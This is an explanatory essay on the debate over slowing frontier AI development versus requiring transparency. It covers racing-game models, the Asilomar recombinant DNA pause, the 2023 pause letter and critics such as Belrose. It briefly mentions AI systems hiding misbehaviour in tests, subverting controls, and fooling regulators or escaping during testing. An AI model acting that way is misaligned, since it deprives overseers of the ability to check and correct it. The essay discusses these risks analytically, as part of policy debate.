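# Slowing AI development and making it more transparent: the arguments for and against each

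## Two separate complaints: AI is built too fast, or built badly and in secret

The debate over slowing artificial intelligence (AI) is about how fast companies should make AI systems more capable, and how much outsiders should be able to see and check. A small number of firms, most of them in the United States and China, build the strongest systems. Some critics want those firms to slow down. Others are less concerned about speed than about how the firms work. They suspect the firms are careless and complain that nobody outside can tell whether they are. People often make both complaints together, so a politician may respond to one with the remedy for the other.

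### The basic terms

An AI model is a computer program that learns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. During training, the developer's computers adjust billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs improve. *Training compute* is the number of calculations this takes, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. More compute has generally produced better models, but it also costs more. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped prepare, estimates that development costs for leading models have grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020.

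A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time, so which models qualify changes over time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed threshold of training compute, though some current rules do. Bengio and colleagues warn that developers can now improve results by using more compute when a model answers, which makes a training-compute threshold a less reliable guide to what the model can do.

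*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means an AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, and *superintelligence* means one that far exceeds humans at nearly every cognitive task. *Alignment* is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. It is hard partly because training rewards a measurable stand-in for the real goal. For example, a developer may train a model to predict the next word while hoping for a helpful and truthful assistant, but the two aims only partly overlap.

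Capability and safety can advance at different rates, partly because they compete for resources. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, describes a company dividing its chips among paying customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. Gan's illustrative scenario gives half the compute to capability research and 5 percent to safety. Those shares are assumptions, but the journalist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, found a similar imbalance in staffing. By a rough estimate, the people working on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

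AI systems also increasingly do the research that produces better AI systems, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. They could speed up safety research too, but *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests they might speed it up less, because safety is harder to measure than capability. A model that solves more problems has visibly improved, whereas a model that misbehaves less in tests may only have become better at hiding it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) offers some hopeful evidence. AI agents worked on reducing ten known faults, such as deception and flattery, and their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But public benchmarks already existed for all ten faults, so the result is little evidence that agents could reduce faults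 nobody can yet measure.

### Two objections, and two tests

The *pace objection* holds that AI capabilities are advancing too fast, regardless of who builds them or how openly. Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* gives the core argument, which is that making AI safe takes time, and the attempt fails if some stage of development leaves too little time to make the next stage safe. This holds even if AI systems do most of the safety research, because they need time too. Governments also need time, because major laws take years while the best systems improve from month to month.

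The *conduct objection* is that a company builds AI carelessly or secretly, whatever its speed. A developer knows what data it used, what went wrong during training and how the model did in internal tests. Outsiders often know none of this and cannot afford to repeat the work. Bengio and colleagues accept that companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets and keeping models secure, but add that it can also hide bad practice. Carelessness and secrecy are different faults, and a company can have one without the other. The objection joins them because outsiders without information cannot tell a careful company from a careless one. The usual remedy is *transparency*, which means giving outsiders the information or access they need to check what a developer does. This can range from publishing a test report to having an assessor work inside the company.

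One way to separate the two complaints is to ask whether a critic would be satisfied with a fully open company that worked at today's speed. The company would publish its data, code, failed safety tests and accidents, and let outside assessors examine anything, but it would still release a stronger model every few months. A critic who would be satisfied objects to conduct, while one who would still want the company to slow down objects at least partly to pace.

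If an AI company took twice as long over each model but still disclosed nothing, critics who had objected only to its pace would be satisfied. Those who had objected to its conduct would not, whether or not they had also objected to its pace.

Real answers tend to mix the two complaints. Some people would accept today's speed from the open company if its disclosures showed safety work keeping up, so their objection to pace depends on evidence they do not have. Many people would also ask how anyone knows that the secretive company has halved its speed.

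### Four positions

Agnes, a retired inspector of nuclear plants, wants AI development to be slower and more open. She asks her legislature for a licensing law that would require permits for training runs above a set size, inspectors in the data centres, and publication of every safety test. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, an essay by one of the writers of a detailed slowdown scenario, defends a more ambitious version of her view. The essayist guesses that the chance of a "great future" is 95 percent after a well-run ten-year slowdown, 50 percent after ten years under a crude cap on compute, and 20 percent with no slowdown. The essayist therefore expects more from running a slowdown well than from merely having one. Openness matters here because somebody must judge which research is safe to continue, and a wide group of auditors and scientists with access can judge that better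 than an isolated regulator.

Tomas, a virologist, wants AI development to be slower but not more open. He remembers arguments over publishing the recipes for dangerous pathogens. He asks for a cap on training compute, enforced by inspectors who report confidentially to the government, and for penalties on anyone who leaks a training method. He could cite the Plan A essay, which estimates that secret projects could use 38 percent of total progress if companies published all their training methods, compared with 7 percent under strict secrecy. But the essay also estimates that the wider world would get 90 percent of safety-relevant information under full publication and none under strict secrecy.

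Ines edits a consumer magazine and finds AI useful. She sees no reason to slow it down and would vote against a cap. She only wants it to be more open. Her bill would require companies to disclose where their training data came from, publish test results, report accidents promptly and refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers.

Walter, an oncologist, wants neither a slowdown nor disclosure rules. He measures delay by the number of patients it harms, and he expects such rules to burden careful companies with paperwork and give their research to competitors. He asks the legislature to rely on existing liability law and to approve new drugs faster. He can hold this position without thinking AI is harmless. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours binding rules for frontier models but accepts two of Walter's points: regulators often lack the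 information to weigh complicated trade-offs, and today's drug-approval system could become overloaded when AI multiplies the number of candidate drugs.

### What "slower" can mean

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) counts three things as slowing down: reducing the speed of AI progress in general, moving effort from riskier work to safer work, and halting particular kinds of work until people have strong reason to think them safe. A legislature also has to choose the stage at which to act.

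A slowdown can target training, usually by capping compute. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that such a cap slows progress without stopping it, because developers keep finding better data and algorithms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore restricts some AI research as well as limiting computing power.

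Amodei wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that outside testers find unacceptably dangerous, much as aviation authorities can ground aircraft.

A slowdown can also target the use of AI in AI research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested making companies do their research with models that are nine months old. Another of its options reserves 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, which leaves 5 percent for building stronger models. According to Gan, a regulator would have to observe which model the researchers use under the first option, and how the company classifies its computing under the second. An experiment that makes a model more reliable could plausibly count as either safety research or product development.

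Four words for the request itself also differ:

- A *slowdown* reduces the rate of improvement and stops nothing.
- A *pause* stops a defined activity for a time, like the six months that an open letter requested in 2023.
- A *moratorium* bans an activity until stated conditions are met, so everything hangs on who judges the conditions. Finke looked at arms-control and environmental treaties for a model and found none that specified the conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse.
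- A *conditional pause* is a promise to stop only if a stated danger sign appears or a stated safeguard is missing.

The conditional pause requires the least of a company today, but it is easy to write one too vague to mean much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a company that promised to pause development "when necessary" without saying what would trigger the pause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* objects to waiting for a warning sign, because researchers cannot reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear and the sign may come too late. The case for waiting is that safety researchers learn more from advanced models than from weak ones. *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a debate on the subject, describes a "surgical" pause just before AI becomes dangerous, but concedes that nobody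 may know when that is.

### What each remedy changes

| Remedy | What it changes | What it costs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rules | What outsiders know | Trade secrets and staff time; some methods reach rivals | Companies publish little of use, or nobody acts on it |
| Cap or pause on large training runs | How quickly developers can build larger models | Later benefits; inspection of data centres | Chips and methods pile up, and progress jumps when the limit ends |
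| Power to block release | What customers can use | Later products; the risk of political favouritism | The company keeps using the model internally |
| Limit on AI in AI research | How far AI speeds up its own development | Slower research, perhaps including safety research | The regulator cannot see which model the staff use |

Some people who favour restraint worry that a cap would be followed by a jump in AI progress, which people in the field attribute to a *compute overhang*. *We're not ready* warns that banning only large training runs, while leaving algorithms and chip production unrestricted, could lead to much faster progress than having no ban.

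Disclosure doesn't necessarily slow AI development. Ines could get every clause of her bill without delaying the next model. A slowdown also doesn't necessarily fix careless practice. A company with poor security still has poor security when it works at half the speed, and a thief has longer to copy its models.

A formula makes the limits of mere delay clearer. In a second paper, Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, writes the monthly hazard of catastrophe as

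λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Here F is the capability of the best model and dF/dt is its rate of increase. The term h(F) is the danger of having a model that capable in use, k(F) is the danger of each further step up, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. If S never changes, the k term adds the same total danger between one level of capability and the next at any speed, because a slower climb adds less danger per month but takes proportionally more months. The h term adds danger with every extra month, so slowing down makes things worse. Slowing down helps only if safety knowledge grows enough in the time gained. In Gan's scenario, a year of ordinary safety research cuts the danger at every later level to about 36 percent of what it would have been, but nobody has measured the real rate.

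### Where the two complaints meet

The pace objection and the conduct objection are separate, yet their remedies may need each other in two ways.

A slowdown has to be checkable, because each company or country that holds back needs to know that its rivals are doing the same, and to find out about cheating early enough to respond. Gan adds that checking gets harder with time. Chips accumulate during a pause, so a cheat needs fewer and fewer months to gain an advantage. In Gan's worked example, two countries can sustain a voluntary agreement until about month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to about month 32, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. Confidential inspectors would be enough for this checking, so Tomas the virologist can ask for a slowdown without asking for openness. But the inspectors would still have to see inside a rival's data centres,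 and governments may regard that access itself as a security threat.

Disclosure may provide evidence for a slowdown. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed to harm. Amodei proposes that companies first report their safety tests and accidents, and that lawmakers later use this record to write binding rules for the risks that turn out to be real. Chan and colleagues suggest that such a record might include how a company divides its compute, how its researchers spend their time and how often AI systems subvert the controls on them. A conditional pause would need measurements like these, because outsiders must be able to observe its trigger to enforce it. The same record might instead show safety research keeping up with capability, which would weaken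 the case for slowing down.

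## Before 2023: a model of racing developers, and the first full case for slowing down

For most of the two decades before 2023, people who feared advanced AI rarely proposed slowing it down. They debated which technologies should be developed first and modelled why competing developers might take too little care. In a December 2022 essay, Katja Grace asked why so few of them had considered the more obvious option of slowing AI down.

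### The order in which technologies arrive

The idea of *differential technological development* comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom doubted that anyone could prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because there are many independent powers and any ban will be broken somewhere. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could be fatal if the technology is a machine that copies itself in the wild. People can still influence how fast each technology arrives, and therefore which arrives first. Bostrom advised slowing down the dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them. For example, a vaccine that exists before an engineered germ is worth much more than the same vaccine five years after it, even if the total amount of progress is the same.

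In 2002 Bostrom argued for building AI sooner. He reasoned that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, and that having it early would reduce other risks. For instance, it could shorten the time between the arrival of dangerous nanomachines and the development of defences against them, whereas getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. Grace quotes the researcher Nick Beckstead making a similar case in 2015, but says she had not heard it much since.

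People who worry about AI now apply the principle within the field, and want safety methods to arrive before the capabilities that need them. Gan's formula reflects the same idea, since delay helps in it only if safety knowledge grows in the meantime. On this view, a uniform slowdown achieves little because it delays safety methods and capabilities equally, without changing which arrives first.

### A race in which caution costs the lead

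The order is hard to control when several teams compete and precautions hold each of them back. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, reduced this problem to a small game:

- There are n teams trying to build the first powerful AI.
- Each team has a capability c, which the model draws at random from between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
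- The team with the highest score, c − s, wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.
- Enmity, e, runs from 0 to 1. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. At e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When µ is large, differences in skill usually decide the race, but a team can win by dropping its precautions when µ is small.

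The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, since the AI works with probability s and success is then worth e more to the team that owns it. The gain is therefore εse/µ. Against that, in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk ε, which costs ε/n. The teams stop cutting when gain equals cost:

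se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose full safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

If two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1 both start at a safety level (s) of 0.8, a cut of 0.01 raises a team's chance of winning from 50 to about 51 percent. The better odds add 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 to its expected payoff, and the lower safety subtracts 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so the team makes the cut, and so does its rival. They keep cutting until s reaches 0.5, where the gain and loss from a further cut are both 0.005. The chance of disaster is then 50 percent, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had chosen full safety. An agreement to do so that both could trust would therefore double their expected payoff. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements as a way out, along with merging teams and building trust.

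With five teams instead of two, s falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. With two teams and half the enmity, s reaches 1 and the danger disappears. In this model, greater enmity always raises the risk. Adding teams usually raises it too, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent, because only weak teams take risks under those conditions and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

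The model does not represent time, so making every team take twice as long would change its results only if it also changed the number of teams, their enmity, or how much they gain by skimping on safety. It therefore supports the pace objection only indirectly, by explaining how teams can end up less cautious than they would all prefer. It also assumes that one winner takes everything, which makes skimping more tempting than it would be if second place had some value.

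### What happens when rivals know each other's strength

Armstrong and colleagues also varied what the teams know, and found to their surprise that knowledge can be dangerous. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1, µ = 2 | Enmity 0.5, µ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 42% |

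When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead, Δ. To overtake, the second team would have to set its safety Δ below the leader's, which stops being worthwhile once the leader's safety is down to Δ/e. Suppose the capabilities are 1.9 and 1.8, with e = 1. The leader then chooses a safety level of only 0.1, which means a 90 percent chance of disaster. If each team knew only its own capability, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.95 in the equilibrium for µ = 2, because a team that strong expects to win without gambling. Making capabilities public therefore makes close races more dangerous. It can also make a race between weak teams safer, because a weak leader that can see it is well ahead has less reason to gamble. This second effect is the larger one in the right-hand column.

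None of this is much of an argument against transparency in general, because the model varies only what is known about c, a team's capability. The game has no regulator, customer or journalist who could react to a team setting s low, so it cannot show what would happen if outsiders learned about safety practice. A company that publishes its accidents and security arrangements discloses something about s, while one that announces how good its next model will be discloses c. Armstrong and colleagues add in a footnote that secrecy can get in the way of trust, which makes agreements harder to reach.

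The finding does apply to disclosures that combine safety and capability information. A report on whether a model can help design a weapon informs the public about a danger, but it also shows rivals how far ahead or behind they are. Developers could publish their safety practices and send capability results to inspectors in confidence, but whether that helps depends on how hostile the rivals are, as the table shows. The safest row in the table is also no longer an option. In 2013 the paper could describe AI researchers as effectively ignorant of their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. A company with finished models and test scores has a much better idea, so the realistic choice is between the lower two rows.

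### Grace's case for trying

Grace had spent months asking people who feared extinction from AI why they did not try to slow it down. The most common answers were that a slowdown would hold back the United States and its more careful companies while reckless developers carried on, that coordinating the whole world was hopeless, and that campaigning for delay would betray AI researchers whose goodwill mattered for safety. Others said that a few years' delay was pointless, that regulators would not understand what they were regulating, or that fast progress now was safer.

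Grace's reply to the first answer begins by questioning whether the situation is an arms race. Imagine two players who can each build or hold back. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. Now add a chance that if anyone builds, both players lose 10 units in a catastrophe. These are one player's expected payoffs:

| Chance of catastrophe | Both build | Only this player builds | Only the rival builds | Neither builds |
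|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | 9 | −10 | 0 |
| 50% | −6 | −1 | −10 | 0 |
| 100% | −11 | −11 | −10 | 0 |

In the top row, building is better whatever the rival does, which makes it a true arms race. In the bottom row, building is always worse. In the middle row, the best choice is to copy the rival, so if both players hold back, neither has a reason to start building. With these payoffs, the boundaries between the rows fall at 45 and 90 percent.

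Grace stresses that the numbers are invented, and that human extinction would be far more than ten times as bad as paying for the research. A larger loss would move only one of the boundaries. If a catastrophe meant a loss of 90 units instead of 10, building alone would stop being worthwhile at a risk of 9 percent. The upper boundary would stay at 90 percent, because in this game a second builder adds no danger beyond what the first has created. So the argument for racing still holds wherever a rival will build regardless, and people later argued over the evidence on whether China would. Grace accepts that holding back makes little sense against an opponent known to be racing, and recommends talking to the opponent.

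A second model lets the players divide their effort between safety and capability. In one example, the rival puts everything into capability, and a player that puts everything into safety gives up its chance of coming first. Unaligned AI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom. Putting everything into safety is still the best choice, because half of the safety work carries over to the rival, and losing to a half-safe rival is better than winning without safety. Armstrong and colleagues' game excludes this possibility because a loser's precautions are wasted. The result depends on the rival using the safety work, which Grace's friends doubted it would do.

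On coordination, Grace points out that people often behave alike without a treaty. For example, people avoid eating sand without any agreement to do so. If building a certain kind of AI were plainly bad for whoever built it, good information might be enough to deter them, and different places could adopt similar laws without central direction. On betrayal, Grace cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 percent. People with that worry may welcome caution. And even a one-year delay would give eight billion people another year to do something useful, while politics and public opinion shifted.

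Grace's reply about ignorant regulators is weaker. She says that obstruction doesn't require good judgment, since clumsy rules slow things down all the time. Such rules can slow AI, but differential development also requires safety research to advance relative to dangerous work. A clumsy rule may delay safety research as much as anything else, which would waste the extra time. Grace also leaves the case for going faster unanswered and says the considerations could go either way, including the familiar argument for saving any pause until just before AI becomes dangerous. She therefore concludes only that some slowing is probably a good idea and that the subject deserves the kind of effort people already put into alignment.

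### Technologies that societies held back

Grace counters the feeling that technology cannot be stopped by listing cases where worry about safety or ethics slowed something valuable, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and much medical research. Some of this restraint meant giving up large potential benefits. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

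Human genetic modification is perhaps the most telling example. Countries barely pursue it, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to avoid it. A scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison. But a country would wait decades for any advantage from edited children, while a company can sell a better AI model within weeks, so the temptation to develop AI is much stronger.

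In another precedent, around the start of the Second World War, the physicist Leo Szilard and colleagues arranged for journals to register papers on nuclear research but delay printing them, so that the results would not help Germany. Time's *Doomsday* compares the 1974 pause in genetic research with the physicists' appeal. But the physicists continued their own work and sought to slow a rival through secrecy, while the biologists publicly paused theirs.

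### The recombinant DNA pause of 1974 to 1975

Recombinant DNA is genetic material joined from different organisms. In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, described a plan to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by a former director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

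Berg's restraint did not bind anyone else. By 1973 a new enzyme had made it easy to join DNA from almost any two sources, and Time reports that other scientists were soon asking for materials to do the kind of experiment Berg had given up. The National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to form a committee. Its eleven members published their appeal on 26 July 1974, as Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

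- making bacteria resistant to antibiotics, or able to produce toxins, where such bacteria did not already have those traits
- joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria or other viruses.

They only asked colleagues to weigh carefully a third kind of work, putting animal DNA into bacteria. The voluntary moratorium on the first two kinds was to last until scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules spreading. They acknowledged in the letter that their concern was based on potential risk, with few experimental data behind it.

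Everyone complied with the moratorium, as far as historians can tell. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. The bacterial geneticist Roy Curtiss gave up experiments already under way and circulated a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter limits.

The pause lasted seven months. It ended on 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, where about 150 scientists from 13 countries had spent three and a half days arguing. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted the moratorium lifted without strict rules. On the last evening a law professor explained what might happen to scientists whose experiments hurt somebody, and this frightened the audience into wanting an agreement. The next morning the scientists voted overwhelmingly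 to proceed with the work under safeguards. Four or five people, including Watson, opposed the final statement.

By then scientists could see a safer way to do the experiments, using weakened bacteria that would be unlikely to survive outside the laboratory, though nobody had shown that the experiments were safe. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sorted experiments into four levels of risk and matched each to a level of containment. At the lowest level, researchers had to wear laboratory coats and not eat at the bench. The highest required air locks, and showers on the way out. Some work remained off limits, including copying DNA from highly dangerous germs. The NIH adopted the statement as interim rules the following day. The complete stop had been short, but according to Fredrickson the restrictions that replaced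 it were not substantially relaxed until the end of 1978, almost four years later.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Asilomar became a model, and *Trust in Science* traces the same sequence in the later debate over editing human embryos, from private discussions to a published letter and then a conference. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, describes the meeting's reputation as near-mythic and says its legacy is its approach to self-regulation more than any particular rule. Critics of that approach at the time included the activist group Science for the People, which sent the conference an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own. The organisers let in 16 journalists but kept biological weapons and human genetic engineering off the agenda.

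*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), an earlier study written to find lessons for AI, concludes that the dangers proved close to non-existent. Researchers still disagree about whether the scientists of 1974 should have known that. The precedent therefore shows that a field will stop for some months over a speculative danger, but it gives little idea of what the scientists would have done if the danger had begun to look real and the stop had needed to last years. Many of them wanted to get back to work, and several noticed that their colleagues tended to find everyone's experiments risky except their own. Pollack admitted that he might have explained away his concerns if his own research had been at stake.

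Biologists could also specify which experiments they were giving up. A laboratory knew whether it was joining a tumour virus to a bacterial gene, and could do other research meanwhile. In AI, the worrying abilities tend to come from the same training that makes a model more useful in general, so there is no short list of experiments to set aside. AI also has no established counterpart to a bacterium that dies outside the laboratory. However, Fredrickson observes that the forbidden experiments were the ones that would eventually be needed to assess the risks, and AI researchers who oppose a pause say much the same about advanced models.

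The field was also small, and one public body, the NIH, paid for most of it. The NIH could enforce the later rules by withholding grants, although the moratorium had held without enforcement. Private companies pay for most frontier AI, and no single funder could enforce rules on them in the same way.

Biology was already becoming commercial before the pause ended. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. Herbert Boyer, another signatory of the letter, co-founded the company Genentech in 1976. In the race to clone the insulin gene that followed, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco broke the new safety rules. Grace's Asilomar study offers some evidence on the other side, since companies followed the NIH rules more strictly than most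 universities did, though they weren't obliged to. They had more money to spend on safety and strong incentives to comply. But by then the rules allowed work to continue under certain conditions, and it is much easier to ask a company to accept conditions than to stop.

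## 2023: the call for a six-month pause, and the objections to it

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published in March by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with extreme risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that same month. Unlike the biologists of 1974, who could name the experiments they were giving up, the institute had no list of experiments to stop, so it used an existing product as the limit. Early signatories included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the businessman Elon Musk, and the total eventually reached 31,810.

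### Speed and conduct in the letter

| Request | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| All laboratories stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Speed |
| The pause includes all key actors, and outsiders can verify it | Speed, though verification needs some openness |
| Governments impose a moratorium if the laboratories do not stop quickly | Speed |
| Laboratories and independent experts write shared safety protocols, which outside experts audit | Conduct |
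| Researchers concentrate on making today's systems safer, more accurate and more transparent | Mostly conduct |
| New regulators keep track of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power | Both |
| Developers mark synthetic media, submit to audits and pay for harm their systems cause | Conduct |
| Governments fund safety research and prepare for economic and political disruption | Neither |

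About half of the letter's requests concern the speed of AI development, and the rest concern developers' conduct. Only the request for a pause specifies a length and a start date, and it gave the letter its title. To justify its timing, the institute cited OpenAI, which had written that at some point it might become important to have independent review before training, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit the growth of computing power. The review would address bad conduct, and the limit would address speed. The institute replied that the time had come for both.

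The signatories called for a six-month pause and for protocols strict enough to make a system safe beyond a reasonable doubt, but they did not make the end of the pause depend on having those protocols. No developer knew how to demonstrate that level of safety in 2023. A company could have met the first request in full by stopping for six months, then resumed work without agreeing to any protocols.

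In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute said it did not want to ban AI research in general, or products already on the market. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whose work the institute had cited, objected in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT4", the limit the letter set. It could mean a model that took more computing power to train, or one that could do more. Better methods can make a model more capable without using more computing power, and which meaning applies matters a good deal for what happens when a pause ends.

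### A stop with no end date

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had worked on AGI since 2001, thought the letter did not go far enough, Business Insider reported. He called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), published in TIME on 29 March.

Engineers usually learn from a failure and try again, but Yudkowsky argued that nobody would be left to learn from an AI that killed everyone, so people would have to get the first critical attempt right. He saw no plan for doing so, and wrote in the TIME article that if AGI research had to meet even the standards for a road bridge, the whole field would close the next day. He wanted a ban on large training runs. He wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to enforce it, and to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it.

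Yudkowsky's objection is almost entirely about the pace of development. He does fault the field's standards, but he thinks nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe, so no company could satisfy him by publishing more or testing harder. In his view, a six-month pause would be of little use because development has to stop until that problem is solved.

### The "Stochastic Parrots" reply

The first work in the institute's footnotes was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models. Four of the people who wrote it, including Mitchell, publicly rejected the letter on 31 March. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected that talk of "powerful digital minds" distracted from harm that companies were already causing. They pointed to exploited workers, stolen data, a flood of synthetic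 media and the concentration of power in a few hands.

Gebru and colleagues asked for regulation that enforces transparency. Companies would have to tell people when they are seeing synthetic media, disclose their training data and model architectures, and be accountable for their products' outputs. The people most affected would have a say, including artists whose work companies had taken and workers traumatised by filtering model outputs. Gebru and colleagues also denied that speed was the main issue, or that the race was a fixed path "where our only choice is how fast to run".

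None of their demands depends on how often a company releases a model. A company could answer most of their complaints at today's pace by disclosing its data, paying for it, treating its workers well and accepting liability. Halving its pace alone would answer none of them. The statement is an early and clear case of objecting to companies' conduct but not to their pace.

Gebru and colleagues overstate their case when they write that the letter addresses none of the present harms. The signatories had asked for liability and for watermarks on synthetic media, and the statement endorses the watermarks. The complaint about priorities is fairer, since a six-month pause would have done nothing for the workers or the artists. Later models have made it hard to keep calling powerful AI imaginary, but the statement's demand for disclosure never depended on that claim. If anything, outsiders have more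 reason to ask what went into a more capable system. Disclosing model architectures is harder to justify, since rivals could use them too.

### Five positions among people who feared AI

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to work out how to do the most good, held a debate about pausing AI. All the participants thought AI dangerous and possibly fatal to humanity, but they could not agree on what a pause was, let alone whether to want one. The blogger Scott Alexander sorted their views into five categories in *Pause For Thought*:

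- A *simple pause* stops large training runs for a fixed time, as the Future of Life Institute had proposed. The organisers could not find anybody to defend it. Most participants expected companies to need more than six months of preparation before their next big run anyway.
- A *surgical pause* starts just before AI becomes dangerous and lasts slightly less time than the leader's advantage over its rivals. A single leading company could do this alone, by spending its lead on safety.
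- A *regulatory pause* lasts until a competent regulator exists. David Manheim proposed an agency that would approve small models quickly and test frontier models for abilities such as hacking or copying themselves.
- A *total stop* is for people who expect an AI to fool the regulator or escape during testing. Governments would have to tighten it every year, because better chips and methods would eventually let people train dangerous models on a laptop.
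- *No pause* means carrying on at the current rate.

Alexander was willing to consider a regulatory or surgical pause, but would consider a strong one only if other countries joined. Holly Elmore, who was leading protests outside Meta's San Francisco office, thought these categories understated what her side was asking for. She told Alexander that most campaigners wanted a long pause to give safety research and regulation time to succeed, and that if the research never succeeded, people would at least stay alive in the meantime.

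### Belrose's case that a pause would backfire

The AI researcher Nora Belrose made the fullest case against a pause in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She argued that engineers make complicated things work by repeatedly observing how they misbehave and correcting them. A pause would interrupt this process by limiting alignment researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, and she could hardly imagine GPT-4 being better aligned than it was. Users could trick it into saying harmful things, but she took that as a sign of gullibility, not misalignment, because even a loyal human assistant can be tricked.

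As evidence, she pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study. They worked mainly on theory, and she judged most of the results useless or misleading. She expected a pause to recreate those conditions, with false ideas becoming orthodoxy because nobody could test them.

Belrose was also optimistic about the methods developers already had. They can read and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. A secret plan to kill people doesn't improve a model's score, so she expected training to remove it.

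She feared that a pause could lead to a sudden jump in capability. When each model is only a little stronger than the last, developers can use the old, well-tested one to help check the new one. She expected progress to be gradual without a pause, partly because extra computing power brings diminishing returns. During a pause, governments would probably restrict training but not chip research, since the same chips are used for games and science. Chip performance per dollar had been doubling every two and a half years, so as soon as a ten-year pause ended, developers would have access to chips 16 times better for the money.

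Her remaining argument concerned the pause that governments would actually adopt. She thought a worldwide agreement very unlikely, because any country could gain so much by refusing or cheating, and so she assumed that some Western countries would pause alone. She predicted ten consequences:

- Illegal laboratories would rent computers abroad, the least cautious researchers would work remotely for foreign companies, and governments outside the pause would invest heavily to get ahead.
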